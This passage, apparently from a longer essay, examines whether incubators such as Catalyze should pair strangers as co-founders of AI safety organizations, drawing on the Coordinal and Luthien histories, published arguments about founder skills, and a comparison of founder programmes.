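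Mehta gave a fuller history in a 2026 postmortem. Catalyze's formal process first matched Mehta with someone else, but the two soon split, towards the end of January 2025, during the London phase. Mehta then started working with Thibodeau, who was in the same cohort and interested in the same problem.

Mehta says the pair secured a $125,000 investment in April 2025. The funder had turned both of them down when they pitched separately at Catalyze. Mehta attributes the change of mind to a new introduction and an email that took three hours to write, though the pair may have looked more convincing than either founder alone.

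Mehta and Thibodeau separated in October 2025, after about nine months. They would have passed Catalyze's four-month test, which is a low bar for people starting an organization. Mehta found a third partner in November, parted from them in late January 2026, and carried on alone. In April, Coefficient Giving turned down a proposed budget of $1 million, citing too little research experience, and Mehta wound the organization down.

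Mehta believes that both of the later splits were right and should have come sooner, and that it might have been better to go solo from the start. According to the postmortem, the advice that "you need a cofounder" is partly a hedge that protects funders and investors. But Mehta also regrets trying to build an organization, do the research engineering and run the cloud infrastructure, often without help. These complaints are consistent if the difficulty was finding the right partner. Mehta and Thibodeau both came from AI safety research and could write software, and by August 2025 they were building separate products. Someone who wanted to handle the fundraising and administration might have relieved Mehta of more work. The unsuccessful budget included a half-time chief operating officer.

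However, a better match might not have saved Coordinal. Mehta says that AI companies kept building similar tools faster than a small outside group could, and that after computing and contractor costs, the $125,000 would have paid two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for at most six months. Mehta also spent too long on the platform before showing people results.

### Luthien

Jai Dhyani's Luthien had the strongest start of the three organizations that Catalyze highlighted. It built tools for AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they are working against their users. Within two months it secured nearly $190,000 through Catalyze's funding circle. Dhyani, still its only member when raising money after the pilot, reported a $150,000 seed grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and $30,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This was more than Coordinal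 had raised with two founders.

Luthien later got a second founder. CoMotion's *Luthien*, a University of Washington listing, names Scott Wofford as co-founder. Wofford is not in Catalyze's announcement, so Wofford and the first founder probably became partners outside the pilot. In early 2026 they were turning Luthien from a nonprofit into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The main reasons given in Luthien (2026) are that grants moved too slowly and that an accelerator they had joined required a for-profit structure.

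By the summer Dhyani had written a postmortem of Luthien and moved on. Separatrix's *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs* calls Luthien a previous project and says about $30,000 of Luthien's money was left. Separatrix studies how to make cooperation between people and AI systems more likely. Dhyani works on it full-time with Crystal Stellwagen, a software engineer and Dhyani's long-term partner, so the co-founder again came from outside a matching programme.

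Three of the 11 organizations in the announcement had therefore merged, closed or lost their founder to another project within about 18 months. They are a poor guide to the other eight, because people are much more likely to write a postmortem when something has ended. Early closures are also normal for new organizations, including those that AIM incubates.

### From cohorts to introductions

In September 2025, Catalyze was hiring two people to help it expand. It planned to run several programmes a year from 2026, each aimed at a particular gap in AI safety. Instead, it switched that year to supporting founders individually, which includes introducing them to potential co-founders.

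Catalyze now says it has helped about 15 organizations, most of them with six- or seven-figure funding. If this total includes the 11 from the pilot, it has added only about four since. The funding claim is hard to compare with the old target because a six-figure sum can be as little as $100,000. The total also does not separate founders who met through Catalyze from those who arrived with a partner.

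Individual support is attractive after a pilot in which most organizations had one named founder. Catalyze can help people who already have a plan without making them wait for a cohort or do exercises with unsuitable partners. But an introduction usually produces one candidate at a time, and the two people have to arrange their own trial. In a cohort, other potential partners are already present, as Thibodeau was when Mehta's first match failed.

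## Does matching suit AI safety organizations?

Catalyze's pilot produced too few pairs to show whether matching suits AI safety, so people in the field mostly have to rely on arguments. Many of these arguments are about whether there should be more organizations, which is a different question. Even if the field badly needs new organizations, people who have worked together for years could start better ones than matched co-founders would.

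### Can two people supply what one lacks?

The case for matching starts from a shortage of AI safety organizations. Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder and chief executive of Apollo Research, argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that capable applicants far outnumbered the jobs at existing organizations, so many were rejected. Hobbhahn thought one possible reason for the lack of new organizations was that people who could both build an organization and steer a good research agenda "may just be fairly rare".

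In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the research training programme MATS, argues that the people who worry most about AI catastrophes tend to have temperaments poorly suited to founding organizations. He describes them as generally sceptical, risk-averse and drawn to theory, while founders have to win over investors and release unfinished products.

Luc Brinkman and plex divide the skills differently in *Two skillsets you need to launch an impactful AI safety project* (2026). Entrepreneurial skills help founders make something people will use. Impact skills, which include understanding AI safety strategy, help them make sure its use reduces risk. Brinkman and plex roughly define impact as adoption multiplied by effectiveness, where effectiveness means impact per unit of adoption. They say few people have mastered both skillsets, and that they haven't themselves.

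The multiplication is a good argument for pairs. Someone who can attract users but doesn't understand AI safety may achieve very little alone, and so may a strategist whose tool has 12 users, but together they could achieve a lot. Effectiveness can also be negative, in which case a talented entrepreneur makes things worse, so the partner with impact skills needs enough authority to change the plan. That partner may not be the researcher, because someone can be very good at training and testing models without knowing which results would make AI safer.

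None of these authors uses the shortage to argue for matching strangers. Hobbhahn suggests that groups of two to five people work together for half a year and disband if it doesn't go well. Kidd recommends several incubators, including Catalyze, and wants AI safety hubs to hold events for aspiring founders, but doesn't say that founders should come in pairs. Kidd has disclosed advising Catalyze, so he has some stake in incubators. Brinkman and plex want to help readers learn both sets of skills, and their post doesn't discuss co-founders.

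Some people also doubt that researchers need an entrepreneur. Prince and Josh, who were interns at the startup builder Entrepreneurs First, argued in September 2025 that many technical AI safety people would make great founders because they are ambitious, curious and technically able. Kidd names several successful founders in research-heavy roles, including Hobbhahn and Beth Barnes. These examples show that researchers can found organizations, but they don't show how many tried and failed, or how many had a partner who handled the work other than research.

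A researcher could also hire someone with the missing skills. Hobbhahn had expected operations to be a bottleneck at Apollo, but found that many good operations people wanted to work in AI safety. Other organizations can host a new project and manage its money. A researcher with a grant can therefore get help without giving a near-stranger half the authority.

A new organization has no salary to offer before its first grant. One person who replied to Hobbhahn had applied unsuccessfully to a few incubators and venture funds, and thought a co-founder would improve some of the applications. This person had friends with PhDs who would join for a year if there were funding. An incubator could be most useful to someone like this, who can find employees but not a co-founder willing to start before the funding arrives.

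### Who controls the research agenda?

A research agenda often comes from years of one person's thinking, and a generalist who joins later may be unable to tell whether it is good. A commenter on Kidd's post wants more organizations, but thinks anyone running one needs their "own strategic map of the situation", which they can get only by working on the field's core problems. AI safety lacks the correction an ordinary company gets when customers stop buying a bad product, so its founders have to rely more on their own judgement. The commenter expects that many young people who are encouraged to start an AI safety organization will end up selling vaguely safety-related training environments to the big AI companies.

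Kidd replied that founders should work hard on their ideas but needn't publish original research, although the founders of research organizations should often lead papers. For a pair, one founder's strategic map may be enough if that founder has the final say on research. But this weakens one of the usual reasons for having a partner, that each founder can catch the other's mistakes. A generalist can see that the team has missed a deadline or that nobody uses a tool, but may not know whether a failed experiment means the approach is hopeless. An experienced research adviser could help with this, and could do the same for a solo founder.

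Two researchers can judge each other's work, but may each want to pursue their own agenda. Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit that launched in June 2026 as Sequent, plans to give a handful of research directors substantial autonomy over their own areas, including hiring. They will report to Geoffrey Irving, one of its founders. This may work for an organization that hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, but two founders with one seed grant usually have to choose a single agenda.

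An incubator could avoid the problem by supplying the idea, as AIM does, but the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project found that many promising ideas needed months of development first. More ideas are now available. The investment firm Fifty Years describes five possible companies in *Build an Aligned AI Future*, including one that would monitor groups of AI agents and another that would let outside researchers study AI models without being able to steal them. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* track is based on the view that there are more promising ideas than "general managers" to champion them. Hobbhahn thinks a new group could also spend a year or so repeating or extending other people's research while it develops its own ideas.

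These ideas are much less developed than AIM's. Fifty Years gives each of its five ideas only a few paragraphs. More research would help, but as Brinkman and plex point out, nobody can directly measure whether a project has reduced the risk of extinction from AI until it is too late to use the answer. Even with more research, a pair in AI safety would be taking on a less certain idea than most AIM founders do. If MATS is right that managers are scarcer than ideas, that is a reason to recruit more managers, but each idea might need only one.

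### Finding a partner in a small field

Even a fairly large cohort can offer a participant very few good partners. Suppose an incubator accepts ten researchers and ten generalists, so each generalist has ten researchers to choose from. If a generalist is interested in a third of the researchers' agendas and could live in the same city as half of those researchers, only one or two remain, and the generalist may not get on with them. AIM's participants have more choice because they aren't tied to each other's agendas.

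The incubator could recruit more widely. Hobbhahn guessed in 2023 that two to 20 times as many people could contribute to AI safety as there were places for them. By summer 2025, according to Kidd, MATS was accepting 4.3% of its initial applicants. Some of the people it rejected would presumably make good founders.

Experienced researchers are harder to find. Resolution says a shortage of them for founding teams is one of the bottlenecks to spending money on alignment, and acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. It also says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it pays well above the norm for nonprofits and academia. An incubator that offers a stipend, an unfamiliar co-founder and a chance of seed funding will struggle to compete for senior researchers.

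A cohort of mostly junior researchers may find it harder to raise money. In a reply to Hobbhahn, Ajeya Cotra, who was then responsible for technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said the funder had a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's training or career change. Cotra said grants to new organizations often led to complications, particularly with younger and less experienced founders. Cotra was very uncertain about the right policy and had little time to develop one, so the higher bar was not necessarily permanent. Still, pairing two inexperienced people would not have addressed Cotra's concern.

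People can also learn only so much about each other in a few weeks. Resolution's seven founders came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research organization. Resolution says one of the main reasons the two groups joined forces was that they had worked together before. People who have done research together may have seen how the others react when an experiment fails after months of work, which a short trial project can't show.

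Good colleagues don't always make good co-founders. They may never have had to decide whose salary to cut or whether to close an organization. Colleagues on the same research team may also lack the same skills. Many of the people Hobbhahn wanted new organizations to employ had no colleagues in AI safety.

A research fellowship can give people time to work together before they decide whether to found an organization. Cadenza Labs, a research group, started during MATS's third programme, according to a team member's reply to Hobbhahn. Hobbhahn thinks such programmes are good places for a trial because many capable people are around and nobody has to commit long-term. Participants can also see how good someone's research is before they rely on it.

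### Research nonprofits

A nonprofit has no shares to divide, and its board normally has the final authority. If two founders fall out, the board has to be able to decide between them, even if they call themselves equals. This will be difficult if the founders are its only members, or if all the other members are friends of one founder. A newly matched pair therefore needs an independent board sooner than two old friends might. The founders should also agree in writing on who sets the research direction, who hires researchers, and who may continue the work if they separate, since a founder who brought a research agenda to the incubator will probably expect to take it with them.

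Grants can make the partnership even less equal. A funder may support a research organization mainly because it trusts one researcher. Coefficient Giving turned Coordinal down for lack of research experience. Resolution's founders had much stronger records, of a kind no incubator can give a pair in a few months. Irving had led research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and another founder, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured position in mathematics to work on alignment. Coefficient Giving confirmed a $160 million grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation.

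However, $52 million of the grant depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. A generalist who recruits well could be valuable to such an organization, but doesn't have to be an equal co-founder. If the researcher leaves, the funder may see no reason to continue, while the researcher can usually find another operations lead. It may be more honest to hire the generalist as chief operating officer from the start, with clear authority over everything except research.

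Matching should work better for nonprofits whose plans don't depend on one person's research. Two capable generalists could start a training programme or a series of workshops for policymakers, and both could understand the plan and judge how it was going. These organizations are more like AIM's charities. The founders still need good strategic judgement, but they can develop it together and ask specialists for advice.

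### Startups

The co-founders of a startup usually own it, so a bad match can be expensive. They can limit the damage through vesting, which means earning their shares gradually. A common arrangement lasts four years, with no shares earned until the end of the first. If two founders each have half of the company on these terms, one who leaves after nine months keeps nothing, and one who leaves after 18 months keeps 18/48 of their half, or about 19% of the original shares. Without vesting, either could leave with half the company. Vesting makes it safer to start a company with someone from an incubator, but it doesn't help the founders agree on what the company should do.

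Investors also give startups a reason to have two founders. Seldon Lab, which runs an accelerator for AI security startups, welcomes solo founders but prefers teams, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*. The AI2 Incubator, a commercial programme, initially offers $100,000 to solo founders and $200,000 to teams. That is the same amount per person for a team of two, so the larger offer may just allow for a second salary. Both solo founders and teams can eventually get up to $600,000. A researcher who needs money from a firm that funds only teams will have to find a partner anyway.

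A generalist is better placed to contribute to a startup than to a research agenda, because judging customer demand doesn't take much technical knowledge. For example, a generalist can find out whether banks will pay for a tool that monitors AI agents. But sales don't show how well the tool reduces risk, so the founders can still disagree about that. One might want to add whatever features customers ask for, while the other thinks the product no longer addresses any serious risk. Turning customers down becomes harder as the payroll grows.

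Hobbhahn warned that founders who aren't honest with investors about their goals will "surely end up in conflict". In its funding pitch, the accelerator Seldon Labs says its programme could fail if some of the companies drift away from safety-critical problems. Its co-founder Esben Kran says it helped companies in its first batch become public benefit corporations, and blocked a "predatory" investor who might have had a 40% chance of destroying a company's mission two years later. The 40% is Kran's guess, but the danger is plausible.

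A second founder might oppose a bad deal, or might be the one who wants to accept it. Potential co-founders should therefore discuss which customers they would refuse, whether they would publish a result that embarrassed a client, and what they would do if the safest version of the product didn't sell. Two engineers who agree on these questions may be a better match than a researcher and a salesperson who don't, even though the engineers' skills are less complementary.

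### Backing individuals, teams and colleagues

Most other programmes for AI safety founders leave them to find their own partners.

| Programme | Who can join | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| MATS founding track | Individuals | About ten weeks of mentoring and a stipend |
| Fifty Years' 5050 AI track | Individual researchers and engineers, with or without an idea | 13 weeks of workshops and mentoring in 2025; no fee or equity |
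| Constellation's Founders Residency | Solo founders and teams with a tested plan | Six months of office space, advice and introductions; no direct funding |
| Seldon Lab's second batch | Startups, preferably with more than one founder | Three months in San Francisco and an investment of up to $500,000 |
| BlueDot Impact's Incubator Week | Pairs, with occasional exceptions | Five days of joint work and a possible grant of up to $200,000 |

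The founding track at MATS ran for the first time from 28 September to 4 December 2026, and paid fellows $5,000 a month. BlueDot's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, mentored one group. According to MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, fellows who want to start a company first choose a threat and work out how to reduce it, then use their strategy to build a founding team and raise money. A potential partner can see what they would be joining, and the founder knows better which skills are missing. This order avoids the approach of the 2022 human-data group, which chose founders before investigating the idea. But a partner who joins later may have less influence over the plan and feel more like an employee.

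Coefficient Giving allows individuals much more time. One of its incubators is looking for an "ambitious, high-ownership person" and offers up to two years of funding, although it expects most participants to need about a year to develop their plans. During that time, participants can look for a partner or decide they don't need one. Joining doesn't guarantee that Coefficient Giving will fund the project afterwards, but the money, like AIM's stipend, makes it easier to turn down a doubtful match.

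Fifty Years says that 340 scientists and engineers have taken part in 5050, and that alumni have started 78 companies. These figures cover fields from biology to energy, and most of the examples it lists are unrelated to AI safety. The programme teaches participants how to choose a co-founder, but Fifty Years doesn't say how many met theirs there. Niccolo Cymbalist, who co-founded the sailing company Clippership, estimated that the founders would have had about a 10% chance of starting a company without 5050. They quit their jobs at Tesla within weeks of joining. His account suggests that some people who already know a suitable partner mainly need encouragement and advice.

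Programmes that accept existing teams can concentrate on the teams' plans. Seldon Lab says that the companies in its first batch together raised more than $10 million and signed contracts with Anthropic and xAI. It presented six teams from its second batch in April 2026. But accelerators choose companies that already look promising, so these results are weak evidence about whether someone without a partner should find one. Constellation considers solo founders on the same terms as teams, though it says most founders have a partner by the time they arrive.

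At BlueDot Impact's Incubator Week, friends and colleagues can test a partnership without leaving their jobs. Asking someone to do this is much less daunting than asking them to start an organization. Past cohorts had 50 participants, and BlueDot reports that they have raised more than $10 million from other funders. BlueDot doesn't say how many organizations received this money or how many pairs stayed together.

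If two colleagues leave to start an organization, their employer loses both at once. BlueDot Impact recommends keeping employers informed, and advises people to leave only if founding an organization would do more good than their current work. People who already have important jobs in AI safety may find this test hard to meet. An incubator that recruits capable people from other fields takes less away from existing AI safety organizations, even if it must spend more time learning who can work together.
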